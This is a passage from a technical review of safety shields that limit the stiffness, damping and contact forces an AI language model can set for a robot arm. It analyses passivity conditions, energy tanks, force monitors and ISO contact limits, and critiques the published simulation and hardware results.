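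Whether the limits hold depends on where the controller measures position. If it measures on the load's side of the spring and uses stiffness alone, the system is passive only while the virtual stiffness is no greater than the physical spring's. With a 1,000 N/m spring, a fixed range up to 2,000 N/m would therefore allow stiffnesses at which the system isn't passive. If the controller also adds virtual damping on that side, no setting makes the system passive at every frequency.

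If the controller measures position at the motor and a plain spring connects the motor to the arm, any positive stiffness and damping are passive. But the arm then behaves like two springs in series, so the stiffness at the contact is lower than the value the language model sends. In a worked example with a virtual stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a physical spring of 1,000 N/m, somebody pushing slowly feels only 667 N/m.

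To reduce oscillation, Mehta and Losey add a physical damper beside the spring and keep the controller on the motor side. The system is then passive if

K ≤ ((b + D)² + b₁·(b + D))/2m

where m is the motor's mass, b its friction, b₁ the strength of the added damper, and K and D the virtual stiffness and damping. The physical spring's stiffness does not appear. As a worked example, take a 1 kg motor with friction of 10 N·s/m and an added damper of 10 N·s/m. A virtual stiffness of 200 N/m then requires a virtual damping of about 6 N·s/m, and 2,000 N/m requires about 48. A shield could check this almost as quickly as a fixed range.

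The team compared the two arrangements on a single-axis rig with a spring of 1,005 N/m. Control from the load side became unstable as the gains rose, while control from the motor side settled faster and remained stable. However, motor-side control had a larger position error at gains below 200 N/m and lost some of the spring's softness. Over ten sudden impacts, the rig behaved like a spring of 2,292 N/m on average, more than twice as stiff as the physical one, because the damper resists fast movement. The analysis covers only one axis and linear controllers, so applying it to a whole arm would take more work.

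### A different surface

A wrong estimate of surface stiffness matters least for a controller that is actually passive, because passivity doesn't depend on the surface. Admittance control with delay is more sensitive to this error. In the earlier example with 4 ms updates, contact was stable up to about 31,000 N/m. Gains that worked on a surface of 20,000 N/m could therefore make contact unstable on one of 50,000 N/m, even within their fixed ranges.

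A simulation can also accept a movement that will press too hard. In a worked example that ignores damping and the arm's own stiffness, a 5 kg arm touching the softer surface at 0.1 m/s produces a peak force of about 32 N, compared with 50 N on the stiffer one.

The model can also be wrong about how an object moves. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* that small path errors can produce large forces when a stiff arm opens a door or pulls a drawer. As a worked example, if the planned path is 1 cm off in a direction that the hinge blocks, the arm pushes against the hinge with 20 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 2 N at 200 N/m.

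One method draws many possible paths from a learned policy for the same camera image, finds the main directions of movement, and makes the arm stiff in those directions and soft in the others. In simulation and on real objects, the arm pushed less hard against the object's constraints than it did with equal stiffness in every direction. But the directions come from the same policy as the movement. If the policy misjudges a door's hinge in every sample, the arm will be stiff in a direction the door can't move, and the software keeps those gains for the rest of the movement. A force reading would be an independent check.

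### PaCo-VLA's theorem outside its assumptions

The theorem by Cao and colleagues assumes that displacement and speed never exceed their envelopes, the bounds that the software uses to calculate how much energy to deduct from the tank. Suppose the displacement envelope is 5 cm, but a person has pulled the arm 10 cm from its target. Raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m then adds 9 J to the spring. The software calculates only 2.25 J, multiplies it by the charge factor of 1.2, and deducts 2.7 J from the tank, which leaves 6.3 J undeducted (worked example). The charge factor covers displacements up to only about 5.5 cm.

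The theorem's guarantees about the ranges, the damping condition and the tank's level still hold, because none of them depends on the actual displacement. Only the energy guarantee fails, so an engineer would see nothing unusual about the tank in the logs. The separate force monitor might react to such a pull, but the energy proof doesn't include the monitor.

A larger envelope would restore the guarantee, but the deduction grows with the square of the envelope. At 10 cm, the same rise in stiffness deducts 10.8 J, more than the 9.5 J available at the start, so the software would allow only 88% of the rise even when the arm is close to its target. A solution that deducts less energy is to use the measured displacement plus an allowance for sensor error, and to refuse any increase in mass or stiffness when that sum exceeds the envelope. The paper doesn't describe such a rule.

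The theorem's error allowance, ε, raises a similar problem. Cao and colleagues seem to have considered only numerical error, but a real arm can also deviate from the computed motion because a heavy load makes it lag or because its joints flex. For the theorem to cover the real arm, ε has to include these effects, and the paper gives no bound for ε. Even an error of 0.001 J per step would add up to 10 J in 40 seconds at 250 steps a second (worked example).

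### The price of wider margins and adaptation

The simplest remedy for an uncertain mass is to plan for the worst case. If the effective mass may reach 15 kg and the stiffness is 2,000 N/m, this means setting the damping to 346 N·s/m, the critical value for 15 kg. An empty 5 kg arm then takes about 0.6 seconds to return to within 1 mm, instead of 0.3. This approach doesn't work if the range of masses is too wide. With 10 ms of loop delay, a 1 kg arm is stable only up to 140 N·s/m, well below what the heaviest load needs to avoid overshooting (worked example). In that case, it seems better to lower the maximum stiffness or accept some overshoot with the heavy load than to let the arm become unstable without the load.

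Adaptive control instead updates its estimates of unknown quantities as the robot moves. Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, combine it with barrier functions. The basic form of this approach guarantees safety only if the robot starts far enough inside the safe region:

h ≥ e²/2G

Here h is the barrier's margin at the start, e is the initial error in the estimates, and G is the adaptation gain, which sets how quickly the estimates change. The required margin grows with the square of the error. In one of their simulations, the error was about 14 and the gain 250, so the margin had to be at least 0.4. Doubling the error would raise the required margin to 1.6, which exceeds the simulation's largest possible margin of 1 (worked example). The engineer could raise G to reduce the required margin, but a large gain can amplify sensor noise, saturate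 the motors and set off oscillations.

A high-order tuner reduces this problem by using two estimates. The first changes quickly and satisfies the condition above. A filter smooths the first to produce the second, which the controller uses. Because the smoothed estimate lags behind, the barrier needs an extra margin, which grows as the filter gets slower. In the simulations, a moving mass stayed within its limits with or without the filter, but the filtered method needed less control effort and produced smoother commands. A simulated two-link arm also stayed within 30 degrees at each joint, although its target movement went to 45 degrees.

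Mirtaba and Cohen didn't test the method on hardware, and their proof treats the unknown quantities as constant. But a robot's mass changes when it picks up an object mid-task. For the proof to still apply, the starting condition would have to hold again at that moment, with a known bound on how heavy the object could be. This is difficult for a robot that takes things off a shelf, because the robot is closest to the edge of its safe region just when its estimate of the mass is worst.

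## Whether limited gains mean limited force, and what the limits cost the task

Even if the engineer knows the robot's mass exactly and every limit works as intended, the arm can still hit something too hard. Suppose the 5 kg arm runs into a hard surface at 0.1 m/s with its virtual spring and damper off. The surface has to absorb the arm's kinetic energy, so the peak force is

F = v·√(M·k)

where k is the stiffness of the surface. For a surface of 50,000 N/m, the peak is 50 N. The force passes 25 N after about 5 ms, little more than one update of a 250 Hz controller, and peaks after about 16 ms (worked example).

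The virtual stiffness hardly affects the impact force, because the surface gives way by only 1 mm. Over that distance, even a virtual spring of 2,000 N/m changes the force by at most about 2 N. Damping can raise the peak force slightly if the arm's target keeps moving into the surface, because the damper then pushes the arm to keep up with the target. With damping of 200 N·s/m, the peak rises to about 55 N (worked example).

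Stiffness matters more before the impact, because it affects how fast the arm is moving. In the earlier push-and-hold case, the critically damped arm reached 0.12 m/s after release with a stiffness of 200 N/m, and 0.37 m/s with 2,000 N/m. If it hit the hard surface at those speeds, the peak forces would be about 60 N and 180 N (worked example). A lower maximum stiffness therefore helps after a release, but not when a planner sends the arm towards a table too fast.

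So speed and mass need their own limits. To keep the peak force below 25 N in the example, the arm has to slow to 0.05 m/s or have an effective mass of 1.25 kg. Slowing down is usually the better option, since the force is proportional to the speed but only to the square root of the mass.

Slow pressing is easier to limit. When the arm is at rest against something, it presses with a force of K·x, where K is the stiffness and x is the distance between the arm and its target position. A fixed stiffness range limits only K, so an arm at a permitted 2,000 N/m presses with 200 N if its target is 10 cm inside a table. Software can prevent this by keeping the target close to the arm's measured position. To limit the force to 25 N, it must keep the target within 1.25 cm at 2,000 N/m, or 12.5 cm at 200 N/m (worked example).

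### Force, pressure and speed in the standards

Safety standards for industrial robots limit the contact force a person may feel, whatever gains produce it. The current standard for complete installations, ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers two main ways of working near a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring sets the robot's speed according to its distance from people. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard it may be.

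Many of these rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification titled *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the 2025 standard but still lists the older document as current. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which means they are guidance rather than requirements. They may also change, since work on a successor covering biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

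The limits depend on the kind of contact. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, distinguishes quasi-static contact, which traps a body part, from transient contact, which pushes one that can move away. It also says that force and pressure have separate limits, and that pressure matters most at sharp edges. In a worked example, a 50 N push produces a pressure of 50 N/cm² through a 1 cm² pad, but 500 N/cm² through a 0.1 cm² screwdriver tip. A shield that checks only gains or force can't distinguish these cases unless it also has information about which tool the robot is holding.

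A force limit also implies a speed limit. Nini, in *Towards Human-Centered Robot Programming*, uses the formula from ISO/TS 15066 that converts the maximum force into a maximum energy:

E = F²/2k

where k is now the stiffness of the body part. The energy that a collision transfers is ½·μ·v², where v is the closing speed and μ combines the mass of the robot, M, with that of the body part, m:

μ = M·m/(M + m)

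Suppose the permitted force is 100 N and the stiffness is 50,000 N/m. These are illustrative values, not ISO's limits. The permitted energy is then 0.1 J. If a 5 kg arm hits a hand that is free to move and has an effective mass of 1 kg, the closing speed may be up to 0.49 m/s. If the hand is flat against a table and can't move away, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s.

PaCo-VLA's tank starts with 9.5 J available, 95 times the energy in this example. Nini also uses an energy tank, but states that it preserves passivity and does not guarantee against injury in a collision. A separate condition limits the predicted collision energy by adjusting the virtual mass and damping as a person and the robot approach each other. This was tested on a UR10e arm while a motion-capture system tracked the operator's chest. One version added damping after a fast approach pushed the predicted energy over the limit.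 A second version used an optimiser to adjust the values earlier and didn't need that correction. The published recordings are representative runs without deliberate collisions, so they show how the software reacts but not how hard the arm would hit.

Nini also treats the virtual mass as the mass that takes part in the collision. This seems reasonable for soft, slow contact, but doubtful for a hard impact. In the first 5 ms, the controller has time for only one or two updates, so most of the force depends on the real inertia of the links and motors, even if a language model sets the virtual mass to 1 kg.

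The standard is also hard to apply to a robot with a language model. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, including its tool, workpiece and task program, can count as collaborative. A model arguably creates a new application each time it writes a program. Nobody could test them all, so it would be more practical to test the worst combination of speed, mass, stiffness and tool that the shield permits. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) provides methods for measuring the resulting forces and pressures. ISO 10218-2 does not cover household robots or service robots in public places, although they are among the robots most likely to take instructions in ordinary language.

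### What a force monitor can stop

A force monitor responds to the actual contact, so it can catch a bad target or an unexpected obstacle that a limit on gains would miss. Commercial robots often have several such checks. Doosan Robotics' manual page *Robot Limits* describes separate limits on the arm's force, power, speed and momentum. If the robot exceeds any of them, it makes a protective stop. The manual warns that the force after the stop may differ from the limit, because the limit only determines when stopping begins.

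Using several limits helps because no single limit covers every case. For example, a momentum limit needs a speed limit beside it. A 5 kg arm at 0.1 m/s and a 1 kg arm at 0.5 m/s have the same momentum, but against the 50,000 N/m surface the heavier arm produces a peak force of 50 N and the lighter arm 112 N (worked example).

PaCo-VLA's monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed at a lateral force of 15 N and stops it at 25 N. The corresponding torque thresholds are 1 and 2 N·m. The monitor also slows the arm to 30% if the force rises faster than 6,000 N/s, a sign of an impact. An impulse threshold of 6 N·s catches long, moderate pushes, such as 12 N for half a second, if the software adds up the force from the start of the contact.

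The impact at the start of this section would get past some of these checks. Its force rises by at most 5,000 N/s, so they wouldn't classify it as an impact. The force passes 25 N after 5 ms, but if the monitor reads the sensor every 4 ms, it may not detect this until about 9 ms, when the force is 40 N. Even if the motors brake at once with 100 N, the peak is about 43 N (worked example). With real delays in the sensor and motors, the monitor would probably make little difference to the first peak. It would still stop the robot from continuing to push, which matters a great deal if someone's hand is trapped.

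Cao and colleagues list these thresholds only for lateral force, presumably meaning force across the direction of insertion. They list none for force along it. Inserting a connector takes a firm push in that direction, but a robot pressing a connector into somebody's finger would push the same way, and the published settings do not show what would stop it.

### Does restoring the stiffness add energy?

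CompliantVLA-adaptor softens the arm instead of stopping it, by reducing the stiffness the model sets to as little as a fifth of its value. Zhang and colleagues chose this range from experience. They don't publish the formula for values in between or mention accounting for the energy added when stiffness later rises.

Restoring the stiffness can add energy, mainly because a force sensor reads zero as soon as a person lets go, even though the virtual spring is still stretched. Suppose the software cuts a proposed stiffness of 1,000 N/m to 200 N/m when the force reaches 30 N, and restores it when the force falls below 5 N. A person pushes the arm 5 cm from its target. The arm softens at 3 cm, so the person does only 0.61 J of work and ends up holding the arm with 10 N. When the person lets go, the measured force drops to zero and the stiffness returns to 1,000 N/m before the arm has moved far.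 The spring now holds about 1.25 J, roughly twice the energy the person put in.

This release is no more violent than it would be without softening, but the person has less warning because an arm that pushes back with 10 N feels safe to let go of.

A more gradual rule adds less energy. If the factor falls linearly from 1 at 30 N to 0.2 at 50 N, the person does 1.12 J of work and the arm can return 1.25 J when released. However, the force is then 37 N while the person holds the arm. A gradual rule like this can never bring the force back below 30 N while the arm stays at 5 cm, because the softening would end as soon as the force fell that low. With an abrupt rule that has a single threshold, the force would alternate between 50 N and 10 N, because each reading would reverse the previous decision (worked example).

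The simplest remedy is to soften the arm at once but restore its stiffness only when it is close to its target. Raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m adds 0.04 J when the arm is 1 cm from the target, compared with 1 J at 5 cm. With PaCo-VLA, a rise in stiffness after a recovery would also draw energy from the tank, which bounds the total energy but still permits the first release.

### What PaCo-VLA's simulations show

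Cao and colleagues report the most detailed tests of the three systems. The comparison of current, outdated and random proposals described earlier is part of a larger simulated study, in which they kept the shield and the simulated robot the same and changed the information behind the proposals. Each condition had 144 trials, matched across conditions and spread over three kinds of task and three levels of difficulty.

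With current images and the right instruction, the robot succeeded in 141 of the 144 trials. It never succeeded when the instruction named the wrong object, was shuffled or was contradictory, or when the images were masked, but the robot always stayed within the force, torque and passivity limits in these cases.

This design separates the model's contribution from the shield's fairly well. The shield and recovery routine had no success without the model's information. The shield kept the robot within limits even when the model had the wrong information, as long as its proposals were otherwise reasonable. But only 79.2% of trials with random proposals stayed within the limits, so safety also depended partly on the model.

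The 79.2% is hard to interpret further because the team reports no peak forces for these trials. A trial that reached 26 N before the monitor stopped it would presumably count the same as one that reached 200 N. The perfect scores are also somewhat uncertain. Even if 2% of trials went outside the limits in the long run, all 144 trials would stay within them about 5% of the time (worked example).

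The study provides less evidence about stiffness and damping, because a robot that aimed for the wrong object was bound to fail, however good its gains were. A separate wiping test has the same limitation. PaCo-VLA chose the right target and wiping profile in 140 of 144 trials, compared with 9 for a controller that received only the gains, but both completed the wiping path every time. None of the published conditions isolates the effect of the gains by giving the robot the right target and changing only the stiffness and damping.

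Cao and colleagues come closer in their comparison with five conventional controllers, which gave each controller 192 matched trials of simulated connector insertion.

| Controller | Inserted the connector | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | 0% | 97.9% |
| Gains set by rules | 25.5% | 100% |
| Passivity observer, which adds damping when it detects excess energy | 25.0% | 99.0% |
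| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% |
| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% |
| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% |

PaCo-VLA had the highest success rate but also the lowest safety rate, which the paper's discussion of these results doesn't mention. It inserted the connector 61 times, against 50 for the energy tank. Assuming the trials were independent, that gap could easily be due to chance. PaCo-VLA went outside the limits in nine trials, compared with one for the energy tank and none for the rule-based controller, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference (worked example). Since there were no passivity violations, those nine trials must have involved too much force or torque. This test is therefore stronger evidence that PaCo-VLA was rougher than that it was more successful.

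The fixed-gain baseline inserted none of the 192 connectors. A well-chosen constant stiffness would probably have inserted at least a few, so the team may have used a poor setting. The paper doesn't say how the team tuned the conventional controllers.

The effect of a safety filter is clearest where the same model ran with and without one. Adding a filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls movements directly, raised the share of trials within the limits from 87.5% to 95.8%, while its success rate stayed at 26.4%. For OpenVLA, the model that PaCo-VLA builds on, the filter raised safety from 73.1% to 82.7% over 1,200 trials, and success rose from zero to 0.75%. The filter did not measurably reduce task success in these tests, but OpenVLA's success rate could not have fallen because it was already zero without the filter.

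Using the same OpenVLA model, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 24.1% of trials and always stayed within the limits. Much of this gain may come from a design in which the model only has to identify the target and the stage of the task, while ready-made movements handle the rest. The result is a good argument for that design, but it isn't evidence that the model picks good stiffness values.

### The 90 hardware trials

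On a real AUBO-i5 arm, the team compared PaCo-VLA with an energy-tank controller and with a version of the shield that received no task information from the model. Each of the three had 30 attempts to insert a connector, with the same force thresholds. The last column is a worked example that divides insertions by contacts.

| Controller | Reached contact | Inserted | Insertions per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
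| Shield without the model's information | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 69% |
| Energy tank | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 90% |
| PaCo-VLA | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 90% |

PaCo-VLA's lead is large enough to take seriously, despite the small number of trials. But once they had reached contact, PaCo-VLA and the energy tank inserted the connector equally often. The model seems to have helped mainly by getting the connector to the right place. The final sideways error supports this, averaging 0.18 mm for PaCo-VLA and about 0.62 mm for each of the others. The comparison of insertions after contact isn't perfect, since the energy tank may have reached contact only in the easier attempts.

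None of the 90 trials crossed even the 15 N threshold. This is reassuring about the task, but it is little evidence that the protection works, because the monitor never had to intervene. The two comparison controllers were just as safe by this measure. Testing the monitor would require some attempts designed to fail, such as ones with a blocked socket or a target several centimetres too deep.

In a harder test with an electric-car charging plug, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 for π0.5. The two systems differ in almost every part, so the result can't show how much the gains or the shield contributed.

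### Two systems under a 30 N limit

CompliantVLA-adaptor and OmniVIC, by the same team, combined safety and success in a single score. In both sets of simulations, an attempt counted as a failure if the contact force exceeded 30 N three times in a row, even if the robot would have completed the task.

CompliantVLA-adaptor raised the average success rate from 9.86% to 17.29%. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three vision-language-action models on eight tasks, including inserting a peg, opening drawers and putting a mug in a microwave. The best result on any task rose from 54% to 76%. The relative improvement is large, but the robot still failed more than four times out of five on average.

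The comparison can't show that the language model chose good gains. The original systems used position control, so adding the adaptor changed the controller, the source of the gains and the force-based softening together. An impedance controller with a sensible constant stiffness might have produced much of the improvement. The team doesn't report that comparison, though it would have been simple to run. On a real Franka arm, the robot pushed a 3 kg box at 800 to 1,000 N/m and wiped a whiteboard at 400 to 600 N/m without unsafe forces, but the paper gives no success counts for these tests.

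OmniVIC has better evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of ten simulated tasks, none of which had supplied the stored examples. With 500 attempts per method, the rise in average success from 27.0% to 61.4% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Applying the retrieved gains unchanged gave about 39%, so the model's adjustments account for roughly 22 points of the 34-percentage-point rise.

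The original controller is harder to interpret. At its constant stiffness of 150 N/m, a stationary arm would have to be 20 cm from its target to press with 30 N. Impacts may explain why the controller exceeded the limit so often. Another possible explanation is that the simulator multiplies the listed gains by the arm's mass, since the listed damping of 24.5 N·s/m is critical for a mass of 1 kg. A 5 kg arm would then have an actual stiffness of 750 N/m (worked example).

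The team tested constant gains on the real arm, for gently closing a drawer. At 1,000 N/m the robot pushed too hard, and at 300 N/m it couldn't overcome the friction. OmniVIC closed the drawer in all five attempts without exceeding the force limit. This supports changing the stiffness during a task, but the obvious next test would have been a constant value in between, such as 600 N/m. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% (worked example).

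The 30 N rule can miss forces above 30 N. In the impact at the start of this section, the force stays above 30 N for about 19 ms. A sensor that reports 1,000 times a second would record this as a failure, but one that reports 20 times a second could record it at most once, and the attempt would continue. If the software checks each direction separately, as the CompliantVLA-adaptor paper suggests, a force of 29 N in all three directions would also pass, although the total is 50 N (worked example). Both methods in each comparison were held to the same rule, so the improvements may well be real, but a successful attempt would not necessarily have been safe for a person.

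The teams that developed these systems produced all of these results and also chose the tasks, thresholds and baselines. Small choices, such as the stiffness of a fixed-gain baseline, can change the results a lot, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the tests with the same shield and a well-tuned conventional controller.

### Safe values that are wrong for the task

How much a speed limit slows the task depends on how selectively the software applies it. Suppose the arm has to travel 50 cm to a surface and can touch it at no more than 0.05 m/s. Moving at that speed the whole way takes 10 seconds. Traveling at 0.5 m/s and slowing down only for the last 2 cm takes about 1.4 seconds, ignoring braking time. But the faster option depends on knowing where the surface is. If the surface is more than 2 cm closer than the camera estimated, the arm will hit it at 0.5 m/s.

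A force limit can also make a task impossible. A robot limited to 30 N can't close a latch that needs 40 N, and raising the limit for the latch would allow the same force on whatever else the gripper touches. The model could identify the latch and send a request for a higher limit. The engineer would then have to decide whether to trust that request, and a sensible compromise might be to allow the higher limit only for a known object, in one direction, and when no person is within reach.

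A value can be well within every limit and still be wrong for the task. At 30 N, the robot could crush a paper cup. At a seemingly cautious 200 N/m, it could fail to seat a connector, leaving a loose contact that is found only later. Neither error would appear in a count of force or passivity violations. In an extreme case, PaCo-VLA's trials with the wrong instruction had a perfect safety score but no completed tasks. A safety rate should therefore always appear with a success rate, and preferably with the peak forces and the number of times the shield changed a proposal. If the shield rarely intervenes, the model may be good or the limits may be too loose to matter.
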